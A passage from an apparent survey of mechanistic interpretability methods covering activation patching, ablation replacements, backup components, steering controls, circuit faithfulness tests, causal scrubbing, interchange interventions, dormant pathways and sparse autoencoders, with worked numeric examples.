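It is wrong about noising. In the AND circuit, the model stops refusing when A is given its harmless value and B is left unchanged. So on that prompt, the model would not have refused if A had taken that value. This is a counterfactual about a single run, which a rerun settles, as explained earlier. The disagreement is partly about terminology, because Joshi and colleagues recommend noising as a practical test of necessity. Their formula for sufficiency is also too weak. It requires only that the average output differ from the unmodified model's, and a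 noising patch that destroys the behaviour also meets that requirement.

Whether a component is necessary always depends on the prompt, the replacement value and how the rest of the network responds. In the OR circuit, A is involved but not necessary by itself because of the redundancy described earlier. Testing every combination of components is rarely practical, because a model with 1,000 heads has 499,500 pairs, and a behaviour may have three or more backups. Necessity also does not show that a proposed circuit is the only one that fits the evidence.

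### The corruption and the metric

Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. One replaces the key words with similar ones, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. The other adds random noise to the embeddings of the key words, which doesn't require a matching prompt. In tests of GPT-2 XL on factual questions, noise produced a clear peak in the MLP effects around layer 16. The peak was two to five times as high as with word swaps, which produced one that barely stood out.

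A likely reason is that noise disrupts the network as well as removing information. Zhang and Nanda studied this in GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already found a circuit for this task, which includes "name mover" heads that copy the answer to the output. On clean prompts, these heads put 58% of their attention on the correct name. After a word swap, they attended to the new answer in the same way. After noise, they put 26% on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring the heads that direct the name movers' attention brought the normalised logit difference back to 1.04 after a swap but only to 0.49 after noise.

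The results also depend on which words the researcher corrupts. Zhang and Nanda detected at most one of the three name movers when they corrupted the second "John", but they found all three with almost every technique when they corrupted the first two names instead.

The choice of metric can also hide components. Probability may miss heads that work against the right answer, because it can't fall below zero. In one test, the corrupted run gave the right name a probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the mean, which here meant −0.027 or lower. A head already known to suppress the right name scored −0.022, so probability missed it, but logit difference detected it.

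Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer logit difference, because the same increase of 2 in a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But logit difference can give false positives. The corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer, so a patch that merely damages the model may lower that answer's logit and look like a partial restoration. Checking each answer's logit separately reveals this.

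### What to put in place of an ablated component

Ablation doesn't need a second prompt, but the researcher has to choose a replacement value. Suppose an attention head outputs 11 on harmful prompts and 9 on harmless ones, and the refusal score is the head's output minus 10. On a harmful prompt the score is 1. If half of all prompts are harmful, the four common replacements have these effects:

| Replacement | Value | Change in refusal score on a harmful prompt |
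|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −11 |
| Average over all prompts | 10 | −1 |
| Value from a harmless prompt | 9 | −2 |
| Value from a random prompt | 9 or 11 | −2 or 0 |

Zero ablation has by far the largest effect because it also removes the head's average output of 10, which the rest of the network depends on. Zero has no special meaning for an activation, and this head never outputs it. Mean ablation sets the output to 10, so it removes only what varies between prompts, though no prompt produces exactly 10 either. Random replacements are values the head actually outputs, but a single one is noisy, so researchers need to average over many. To find out whether the head matters for telling harmful from harmless requests, the best replacement is its value on a harmless prompt, which makes this a noising patch. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over ablation in most situations.

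### Backup components

After an ablation, later parts of the network may compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared two measures of importance for each layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, using 1,209 factual prompts. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the answer's logit. Its total effect is how much that logit changes when they ablate the layer and let the later layers respond. The total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers, although they had expected it to be at least as large because ablation also deprives later layers of input.

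Researchers found two reasons why ablating an attention layer can lower the answer's logit by less than the layer directly adds to it. A later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, and late MLPs that normally push the answer's logit down pushed it down less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the model, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, ablating a layer that directly adds 2.0 to the answer's logit would lower the final logit by only about 0.6.

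The 0.6 measures how much worse the model does without that layer, not how much the layer contributed in the normal run. Ranking layers by total effect will therefore tend to undervalue those with good backups. Researchers can look for a backup by recording the direct effect of every later component before and after the ablation, then ablating the original component and the suspected backup together.

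McGrath and colleagues found backups in a model trained without dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Some people had suspected that dropout was the cause of backups. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components and so favour networks that can cope.

Layers also counteract each other when nobody intervenes. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that adjacent layers in five of seven model families tend to write partly opposing vectors to the residual stream, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer could write some of the missing content. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, so patching results on GPT-2 may be a poor guide to how other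 models respond.

### Activations the model would never produce

Patching can put a network in a state that no input would produce, even if every value comes from a real run. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose a layer's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are in the disc. A patch that takes the first entry from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from the origin. Grant and colleagues also measured shifts away from natural activations in real models, including shifts caused by patching along the difference between two average activations.

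The shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers' computations. But it may activate a pathway that is inactive on all natural inputs, and the patch can then produce the expected answer through that pathway.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could detect this. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways did nothing on the test prompts, but some interventions activated them. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off to find out which successful interventions had depended on them.

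A patched activation's distance from natural ones was an unreliable sign that an intervention worked through a hidden pathway. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures had AUROCs of only 0.21 to 0.46, so these interventions were usually closer to natural activations than genuine interventions were. Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how much activations naturally vary in each direction, had AUROCs from 0.28 to 0.82 across models and tasks.

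*reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score other models' replies, uses Mahalanobis distance to flag suspicious patches, with a default threshold of 2. That threshold looks far too low. The average squared distance of natural activations equals the number of entries in the vector, so an ordinary activation with 4,096 entries has a distance of about 64. Unless the library rescales the distance, it would flag that activation even without a patch.

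Liu and Chen had more success looking further downstream. They reran each intervention while keeping every later MLP neuron within its range in natural runs with the same output, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. This identified hidden pathways well (AUROC 0.82 to 1.00) when the pathways pushed individual neurons out of range. It did much worse on the three larger models (0.39 to 0.70) when each neuron stayed in its usual range and only the combination was unusual.

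When they applied the test to unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on neurons outside their natural range. This is reassuring for ordinary patching, but the result is little evidence about cases in which every neuron stays in range, because the test had caught at most 2.6% of those when they were planted. The test also did not cover pathways through attention or other token positions. Interventions found by optimisation are more prone to the problem than ordinary patches, because optimisation can select for a hidden pathway.

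A control position can rule out the explanation that any disturbance of the same size would have had the same effect. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports interventions on Gemma 3 at one token position and at the next. The interventions moved the activations away from their natural values by similar amounts at both positions, but had very different effects on the confidence the model expressed. General disruption therefore can't explain the result, although a hidden pathway that only one position can trigger still could.

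### Causal tracing didn't show where to edit

Causal tracing is a form of denoising that Meng and colleagues used to study where models store facts. They added noise to the embeddings of a subject such as "Space Needle", restored the clean activations in part of the network, and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" returned. The average effect was largest in fairly early MLP layers. This result guided their choice of layer for ROME, a method that rewrites one MLP weight matrix so that the model states a different fact.

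Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing predicts where an edit will work. For 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J recalls correctly, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit there. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, the default for the editing method ROME, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

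ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict. That may be part of the explanation, but they also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variance. The relationship was clearest when the edited model had to give the right answer to the same noised input that tracing uses.

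Tracing measures how much restoring an activation raises the probability of the true answer when noise has been added to the subject, whereas edit success measures how much changing the weights raises the probability of a false answer when the subject is intact. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute, so it doesn't have to be made where the fact is stored. Researchers choosing which layer to edit should compare edits at several layers.

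Tracing plots need careful interpretation, even as evidence of where information is. Researchers often restore several neighbouring layers at once, and Zhang and Nanda found that the peak effect was then 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the layers' separate effects. They also found that the metric mattered, since effects at the subject's last token were 4.33 times those at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

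### What steering shows

To steer a model, a researcher adds a multiple of some direction $v$ to its activations:

$$h'=h+\alpha v.$$

For refusal, $v$ might be the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. If the refusal rate rises with $\alpha$, the direction controls refusal under the conditions tested. But the model's refusals may not normally depend on that direction.

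Suppose the refusal score is $a+b$, where $a$ is 1 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones, and $b$ is 0 on every real prompt. Adding 1 to either makes the model refuse a harmless request, so steering can't distinguish them. Patching between a harmful and a harmless prompt can distinguish them, because swapping $a$ changes the model's response and swapping $b$, which is 0 in both runs, does not.

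A researcher who has steered a model along $v$ should therefore also check whether activations on real prompts vary along $v$, and whether refusal stops when a harmful prompt's value along $v$ is replaced with the value a harmless prompt would have. If refusal stops, that is much better evidence than steering alone that the model uses the direction. If refusal continues, the model may still use the direction and have a backup.

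Very strong steering is harder to interpret. Grant and colleagues note that some experiments multiply feature values by up to 15. Patrawala and colleagues suspect that steering has to be this strong because the next layer cancels part of what the researcher adds. They found that this cancellation starts to weaken once a layer's contribution is more than twice its normal size, but they didn't test whether it explains why steering is difficult. More moderate steering seems less risky. When Liu and Chen steered unmodified models with differences between averages, at values of $\alpha$ up to 5, at most 0.2% of the successes depended heavily on neurons outside their natural range. Their test had the same blind spots as before.

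Steering is also unreliable. Joshi and colleagues cite Tan and colleagues' work as an example of directions that accurately predict a property but don't reliably change behaviour when used for steering. In the logit-lens experiments described earlier, steering made models use a chosen word only about half the time. Results can vary between models of similar size. Liu and Chen's patching and steering experiments on unmodified models switched the pronoun 6,732 times in Pythia-6.9B but only 1,053 times in Qwen2.5-7B, over 12 configurations each. Steering can also backfire on some prompts without this being visible in the average, so researchers should report how many prompts showed a change in the intended direction.

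Steering can have side effects on other behaviour. *PatchBench* (2026) tests four intervention methods on 50 prompts that each model originally handled badly. It also tests them on similar prompts and a standard general-knowledge exam, which can show whether a method fixes the original failures but makes the model worse at something else.

### Random directions and harder controls

Adding any large enough vector to a model's activations will change its output, so a steering experiment needs a comparison with random directions. Ablation experiments need the same comparison. In the amnesic probing experiments on BERT, removing random directions did almost as much damage as removing the ones that encoded grammatical dependency.

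As controls, the researcher should add random vectors of the same length as $v$ at the same layer and token positions. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and $v$ is typically about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, so the controls show the effect of adding a vector of that length that is nearly orthogonal to $v$. If $v$ were just another random direction, it would have a 1 in 100 chance of having a larger effect than all of 99 controls on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

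Random directions are an easy control to beat, though. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and later layers may respond more to those high-variance directions. A harder control is to shuffle the harmful and harmless labels, recompute the difference between the averages and rescale it to the length of $v$. Another is the difference between two topics unrelated to harm. Suppose steering along $v$ raises the refusal rate on harmless requests from 5% to 80%, random directions raise it to 7%, and a direction for legal topics raises it to 60%. The steering vector beats the random directions, but most of its effect may have nothing to do with harm.

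## When interventions support a claim about the algorithm

Patching and ablation can show that a component matters. To support a claim about the algorithm, a researcher also has to name the intermediate results, locate each one in the network, and predict how changing it will affect the output. For example, if a chat model first assesses harm and then uses that assessment to decide whether to refuse, replacing the assessment of a harmless prompt with that of a harmful one should produce a refusal, however the two prompts are worded.

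### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known attempt at this in a language model. It studies the name task mentioned earlier, in which GPT-2 small is given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and has to predict the indirect object, "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56.

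The proposed algorithm has three steps: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. The circuit that carries it out has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven classes:

| Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous-token | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate-token | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
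| Induction | Send the same signal by attending to the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | Pass the signal on, so that the name movers avoid "John" |
| Name mover | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | Copy the name if the regular name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues found the heads by path patching backwards from the logits, which shows only that the heads matter. They then tested what each class of heads does. For the name movers, they computed what a head would write if it attended fully to one name. That name's logit was among the five highest more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

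A further experiment distinguished between two versions of the algorithm. The S-inhibition heads might make the name movers avoid the word "John", or avoid the position where it first occurred. Patching the duplicate-token and induction heads with values from sentences that had a different position signal produced at least 88% of the drop in logit difference caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. Using values from sentences with a different name in the same position produced less than 8% of that drop. These earlier heads therefore mostly transmit a position, which a list of important heads would not have shown.

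### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues also tested the circuit as a whole. They ablated every head outside the circuit $C$, replacing each head's output with its mean over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. Let $F(M)$ be the full model's average logit difference, and $F(C)$ the average after this ablation.

A circuit is faithful if $|F(M)-F(C)|$, the gap between the full model's logit difference and the circuit's, is small. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. This score covers only the attention heads, because the MLPs stayed in place. Ablating all the MLPs after the first layer left the model unable to do the task, and the proposed algorithm doesn't explain what those MLPs contribute.

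A circuit can be faithful and still leave out a backup. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to respond alike when both lose the same heads. For every subset $K$ of the circuit,

$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

should be small. It was small for random subsets and for whole classes of heads, but a search for bad cases found subsets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit fails this test.

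Minimality means that every head in the circuit is needed. To test this, the researchers looked for a set $K$ whose removal makes a given head $v$ important, then measured how much $F$ changed when they removed $v$ as well. Every head changed it by at least 1% of the original logit difference, which is a low threshold, especially since they could choose a different $K$ for each head. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied statistical tests to six published circuits. For two of them, removing 20% of the connections had little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model.

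Measuring only faithfulness would have led the researchers to prefer a worse explanation. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads had a faithfulness gap of 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, but it did much worse when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads.

They also used the algorithm to predict a failure. If the model discards repeated names, repeating "Mary" should make it choose the wrong name more often. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the rate at which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%. With an extra sentence about "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so length was not the cause. The prediction was right, but the model still preferred the correct name about three-quarters of the time. The algorithm gives no answer when both names are repeated, so something outside its three steps must contribute to that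 preference.

### The ablation method changes the score

The 87% depends on how Wang and colleagues ablated the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with other reasonable choices, and some gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

One choice is whether to ablate heads or the connections between them. Ablating a connection, as in path patching, changes the input to only one later component. Wang and colleagues described a circuit of connections but tested it by ablating heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the scores rose substantially, and the version closest to the original hypothesis had a median score well over 100%. The scores fell when they used activations from a random prompt instead of the mean, and when they ablated every token position instead of only those outside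 the circuit.

The recovery score also depends on whether you average before or after dividing the circuit's logit differences by the model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The averages are 2.25 for the model and 2 for the circuit, so the circuit recovers 89%. If you compute recovery on each prompt first, you get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found the same kind of rise on the real circuit. The middle half of the per-prompt scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit with a good average score can therefore behave very differently from the model on some prompts.

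Some choices in designing an intervention have a right answer. For example, a circuit defined by connections needs a test on connections. Other choices, such as the ablation method, depend on the research question. Mean ablation preserves the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Zero ablation removes that information, so the circuit has to supply it too. A faithfulness score is incomplete without the ablation method, which is part of what the score measures.

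### Causal scrubbing

A circuit can pass all these tests even if the researcher is wrong about what its parts compute. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests the proposed computation. If an activation represents only one property of the input, replacing it with the activation from any other input that has the same property should make no difference.

In Redwood's example, a model receives three numbers. Under the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first number is above 3, component B checks the second, component D reports whether either check succeeded, and component C is irrelevant. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both pass A's check, so A's activation on one can replace its activation on the other. C's activation can come from any input. The method works back from the output, makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows, all in the same run, and measures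 how much of the model's performance remains.

Redwood Research applied causal scrubbing to a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. A hypothesis about which three heads matter and what two of them depend on recovered 88% of performance. A version that instead made a detailed claim about the third head recovered 84%, and one that included both claims recovered 72%. More specific hypotheses allow more replacements, so their errors are more likely to be detected. In a second model, the usual account of induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, recovered only 35%. Adding further routes for information to the hypothesis raised this to 86%.

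Causal scrubbing can't separate two properties that always occur together in the data. An incomplete hypothesis can also pass the test. If some attention heads normally suppress a shortcut, scrubbing their contribution may make the shortcut look more successful than it is, and that gain can hide other parts missing from the hypothesis.

The percentages are hard to interpret too. One of the method's developers later wrote, "I don't really know what those numbers mean", and suggested checking whether an explanation helps with a separate task, such as finding inputs on which the model fails. The repeated-"Mary" experiment is one such test. The same developer came to doubt that anyone will produce very faithful explanations of anything larger than a toy model. Another researcher, however, reported that explanations of small networks doing modular arithmetic held up quite well.

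### Interchange interventions

Causal scrubbing makes replacements that should leave the behaviour unchanged, while an interchange intervention makes one that should change it in a particular way. Interchange interventions are a form of activation patching with a predicted output for every pair of inputs. The researcher runs the network on a base input, copies in an activation from a source input, and compares the output with what the algorithm would give after the same replacement.

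Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, explain the method with a network that computes "$x_1$ and $x_2$" from two inputs of 0 or 1. It has two hidden units,

$$h_1=0.94x_1-0.34x_2,\qquad h_2=0.34x_1+0.94x_2,$$

and answers "true" if $h_1+h_2>1.8$. It is right on all four inputs. A natural hypothesis is that $h_1$ stores the first input and $h_2$ the second. To test it, take the base $(0,1)$ and copy $h_1$ from the source $(1,1)$. The algorithm now has a 1 from the source and a 1 from the base, so it gives "true". The network has $h_1=0.60$ and $h_2=0.94$, which add up to 1.54, so it gives "false". The hypothesis is wrong, although the network never makes a mistake.

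Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such exchanges on which the two agree. For an algorithm $A$ with intermediate variable $v$, and a network $N$ with activation $h$,

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\Pr_{b,s}\big[\,N_{h\leftarrow h(s)}(b)=A_{v\leftarrow v(s)}(b)\,\big],$$

where $b$ is the base and $s$ the source. In the example, $h_1$ matches on 15 of the 16 possible pairs, an IIA of 94%. That sounds good until one notices that a network which always answered "false" would score 75%. IIA needs the same kind of baseline as a probe's accuracy.

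### Learning which subspace to swap

The network above does store its two inputs separately, but not in separate units. Rotating the hidden vector by 20 degrees gives two new coordinates that equal $x_1$ and $x_2$ exactly, and exchanging those gives an IIA of 100%. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns such a rotation. If $R$ is a matrix whose rows are perpendicular unit vectors, the exchange is

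$$h' = h_b + R^\top(Rh_s-Rh_b).$$

This replaces the part of the base activation that lies in the subspace spanned by the rows of $R$ and leaves the rest unchanged. The network's weights stay fixed, and gradient descent adjusts $R$ to make the outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible. In the original version, the researcher chooses the size of the subspace, while a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns it.

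Geiger and colleagues tested the method on a small network that decides whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. Both (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, because the objects match within both pairs in the first and within neither pair in the second. They hypothesized that the network first computes whether the objects in each pair are equal. In the first layer, the best learned subspaces reached an IIA of 100%, while a search over groups of neurons reached 60%. A rival algorithm that stores only the identity of the first object scored at most 52%, close to chance.

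The perfect scores somewhat overstate the method's accuracy because they are the best of three runs on the data used to learn the rotation. The method failed on small untrained networks, but IIA rose above chance on untrained networks whose hidden layer was far wider than the input. With enough random directions to choose from, the search can find some that steer the output as required. A high score on a wide layer therefore needs to be compared with the score on an untrained network of the same size.

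### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a subspace found this way can control a model even if the model doesn't normally use it. They start with a network that copies its input $x$, with hidden vector $h = (x,0,x)$ and output $2h_2+h_3$. In normal runs, the output comes entirely from the third unit, because the second is always 0 and the first has no effect on the output.

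With base $x=1$ and source $x=5$, exchanging the third unit gives $(1,0,5)$ and the expected output of 5. Exchanging the component along the direction $(1,1,0)$ gives $(3,2,1)$, and the output is again 5. The first unit differs between the two inputs, and the second exchange spreads that difference to the second unit, which had been inactive. Both directions have perfect IIA.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. They learned directions for the order of the two names and patched them between sentences with opposite orders:

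| Patch | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in that MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, keeping only the part that can affect the layer's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching one direction in the MLP layer had a large effect, although patching the whole layer had almost none. MLP layers are prone to this because many of their hidden dimensions cannot affect the output (at least 2,304 of 3,072 in this layer), but activations along many of those dimensions can still differ between prompts. Makelov and colleagues suggest that this also explains why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where tracing had not located them, because the edit may activate a dormant pathway.

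In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed alignment search, object to the word "illusion". They argue that the test in the third row would also reject the copying network's third unit, which everyone accepts as genuine. They calculate that keeping only the part of that unit's direction that can affect the output gives 1.8 instead of 5, but they use a shortened vector. Makelov and colleagues get 5 because they patch along the whole line that the vector spans. The dormant direction also gives 5, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial there, since rotating the hidden layer makes the two directions swap roles.

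The argument about GPT-2 doesn't depend on the toy example. Wu and colleagues consider an IIA of 4.2% a failure to find any structure, and they note that a percentage fall in logit difference can be large when the model was nearly undecided. That is true in general, but this model's average logit difference was about 3.5. A fall of 46.7% reduces the odds in favour of the right name from about 33 to 1 to 6.5 to 1, which is a real effect even if it rarely changes the answer. Both groups are partly right, because the direction can influence the output but is not where the model normally stores the order of the names.

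Wu and colleagues rightly advise learning a direction from many examples and testing it on separate ones. In their factual recall experiment, Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts. Researchers can also compare the result with that of patching the whole component, and they can favor interventions in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues think the problem is less likely.

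### Several explanations can fit

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines networks so small that every candidate explanation can be listed. It finds that several circuits can reproduce the same behaviour, and several algorithms can match the same network perfectly. For example, suppose a network has one hidden unit, $h=x_1+x_2$, and answers "true" when $h$ reaches 2. $h$ could be interpreted as counting the inputs that are on, or as recording whether both are on. Both interpretations correctly predict the output whenever $h$ is replaced with its value from another input.

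Further experiments can sometimes show whether a network stores a relation or only the items it relates. Geiger and colleagues found a subspace in BERT that seemed to record whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". When they swapped its contents between inputs, BERT's output matched the algorithm's 100% of the time. They then learned a second rotation inside that subspace, which split it almost perfectly into the identities of the two words (IIA 97–98%). BERT was therefore storing both words there, rather than a separate record of the entailment relation. The same check on the network that compares pairs of objects gave about 50%, so that network does seem to store the relation itself.

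When no available experiment separates the candidate explanations, a researcher can report all of them as an equivalence class, which Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to specify. This set is enough to predict the effects of more interventions of the same kind, but not what happens on an input where the candidates disagree.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Rotations are a restricted kind of map. Grant and colleagues describe the general form, in which any invertible function can divide the activation into one block for each variable of the algorithm and one block for everything else. Sutter and colleagues proved that with no limit on that function, almost any network matches any algorithm.

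This is because the map can do the computation itself. If each input produces a different activation, the map can identify the input, calculate the algorithm's variables and, after the exchange, return an activation that makes the network produce the required answer. The score then reflects what the map has learned as well as what the network does, much as a powerful probe can learn a task that the model never learned.

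Researchers usually allow only linear maps between the network and the algorithm, because a more flexible map could carry out the algorithm itself, while linear maps are too simple to carry out most algorithms. This works if the network stores its variables linearly. If it doesn't, a linear search will miss them, and researchers have no agreed way to decide how much more flexibility is safe. Testing on new inputs catches maps that have memorised their training pairs, but a flexible map may pass because it has learned the algorithm. Running the same search on an untrained network is more informative, because a map that succeeds equally well there is probably carrying out the algorithm itself.

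### Networks with known circuits

All of these tests would be easier to judge if the model's algorithm were known, as it is for models built with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into a transformer's weights. Miller and colleagues used Tracr to check three automatic methods for finding circuits. One compiled model outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". An earlier study had found that none of the three methods fully recovered this model's circuit, but its reference circuit included a connection that carries only each token's position. Positions are the same for every prompt, so swapping in activations from another prompt can't reveal that connection, while setting it to zero can. When Miller and colleagues matched the reference circuit to the ablation that the methods used, all three recovered it perfectly, which shows that the correct circuit depends on the ablation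 even when the program is known.

Compiled transformers are tiny and unlike trained ones. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes how to train a network towards a chosen algorithm by adjusting its weights until interchange interventions give the results that the algorithm predicts. InterpBench, which Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues released in 2024, uses a stricter version that also stops components outside the intended circuit from affecting the output. Its models have more realistic weights than compiled ones, and one of them performs the indirect-object task. But they were trained to have clean circuits, so a method that succeeds on them may still fail on a model whose computation is more spread out. For example, when Wu and colleagues looked for the order of the names in single heads of GPT-2's layer 8, every head had an IIA of about 0%, although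 the attention layer as a whole reached 48%.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues released the benchmark MIB in 2025. It mostly uses ordinary language models, so it has to score methods by the effects of interventions. It has separate tracks for finding circuits and for finding the variables of a given algorithm. Attribution methods and methods that learn which connections to remove did best on circuits. Distributed alignment search did best on variables, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than individual neurons.

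## What sparse dictionaries can show

In the MIB benchmark, features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better than individual neurons at locating the variables of a known algorithm. But researchers developed SAEs for cases where nobody has a list of variables to look for. An SAE breaks activations down into thousands of features, and a language model then describes each one in words. Someone studying refusal could search those descriptions for features that tend to be active before the model declines a request.

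People who disagree about SAEs are often answering different questions. SAEs might suggest concepts nobody had listed and still fail to find the units the model uses. They might also be worse than a probe at detecting a known concept, or worse than a prompt at steering the model towards it.

### Superposition

Many neurons are hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions. Each feature corresponds to a direction, and most of these directions are nearly perpendicular to one another.

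Suppose a model needs to represent three features in an activation with only two entries. It can use directions 120 degrees apart: harm at $(1, 0)$, French at $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and code at $(-0.5, -0.87)$. A later layer can measure each feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. If only harm is present, the results are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative values to zero recovers harm exactly. If harm and French are both present, the results are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the layer detects the right features at half strength. If all three are present, the directions cancel out and the activation is zero. The scheme works only if few features are active at once. The first neuron responds to all three features, so it is hard to interpret alone.

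This is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can respond to several concepts even in a network with enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE tries to recover the features from the activations. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a much longer vector $z$ of feature activations, and its decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation of $h$:

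$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues use 73,728 features for activations with 2,304 entries. The standard training loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1\big].$$

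The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second adds up the sizes of the feature activations, which discourages the SAE from using many features at once. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers usually fix the length of each feature's direction at 1. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction, without making $z$ any sparser.

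The penalty also makes activations too small when a feature is clearly present. Newer designs avoid this. TopK SAEs keep only the $k$ largest activations for each input, BatchTopK SAEs apply that limit on average across a batch, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature.

The SAE's loss does not involve the model's later layers or its output. The SAE finds a compact description of the activations, so Joshi and colleagues count its features as associational evidence.

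Transcoders and crosscoders extend the SAE to more than one activation. A transcoder, introduced earlier with attribution graphs, predicts an MLP's output from its input, so its features describe what the MLP computes. A crosscoder encodes activations from several layers into one shared $z$ and reconstructs every layer from it, so a feature that persists through ten layers needs one dictionary entry instead of ten. Researchers also train crosscoders on two models at once to compare their features.

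### What a label score measures

An SAE's features are numbered directions, and there are too many to describe by hand. Korznikov and colleagues use a typical labelling procedure. They collect up to 15 of the passages that most strongly activate a feature and prompt GPT-4o-mini for a short description. A second instance of GPT-4o-mini then gets only the description and 100 passages, half of which activate the feature, and predicts which ones do. The label's score is the accuracy of these predictions, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

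A high score means that, on a test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages, the description predicts well whether the feature is active. In real text, the feature may be active much less often, so false alarms can far outnumber correct predictions of activity. If a feature is active in one passage in 1,000 and the description is right 90% of the time for both active and inactive passages, the feature is active in fewer than 1% of the passages where the description predicts it.

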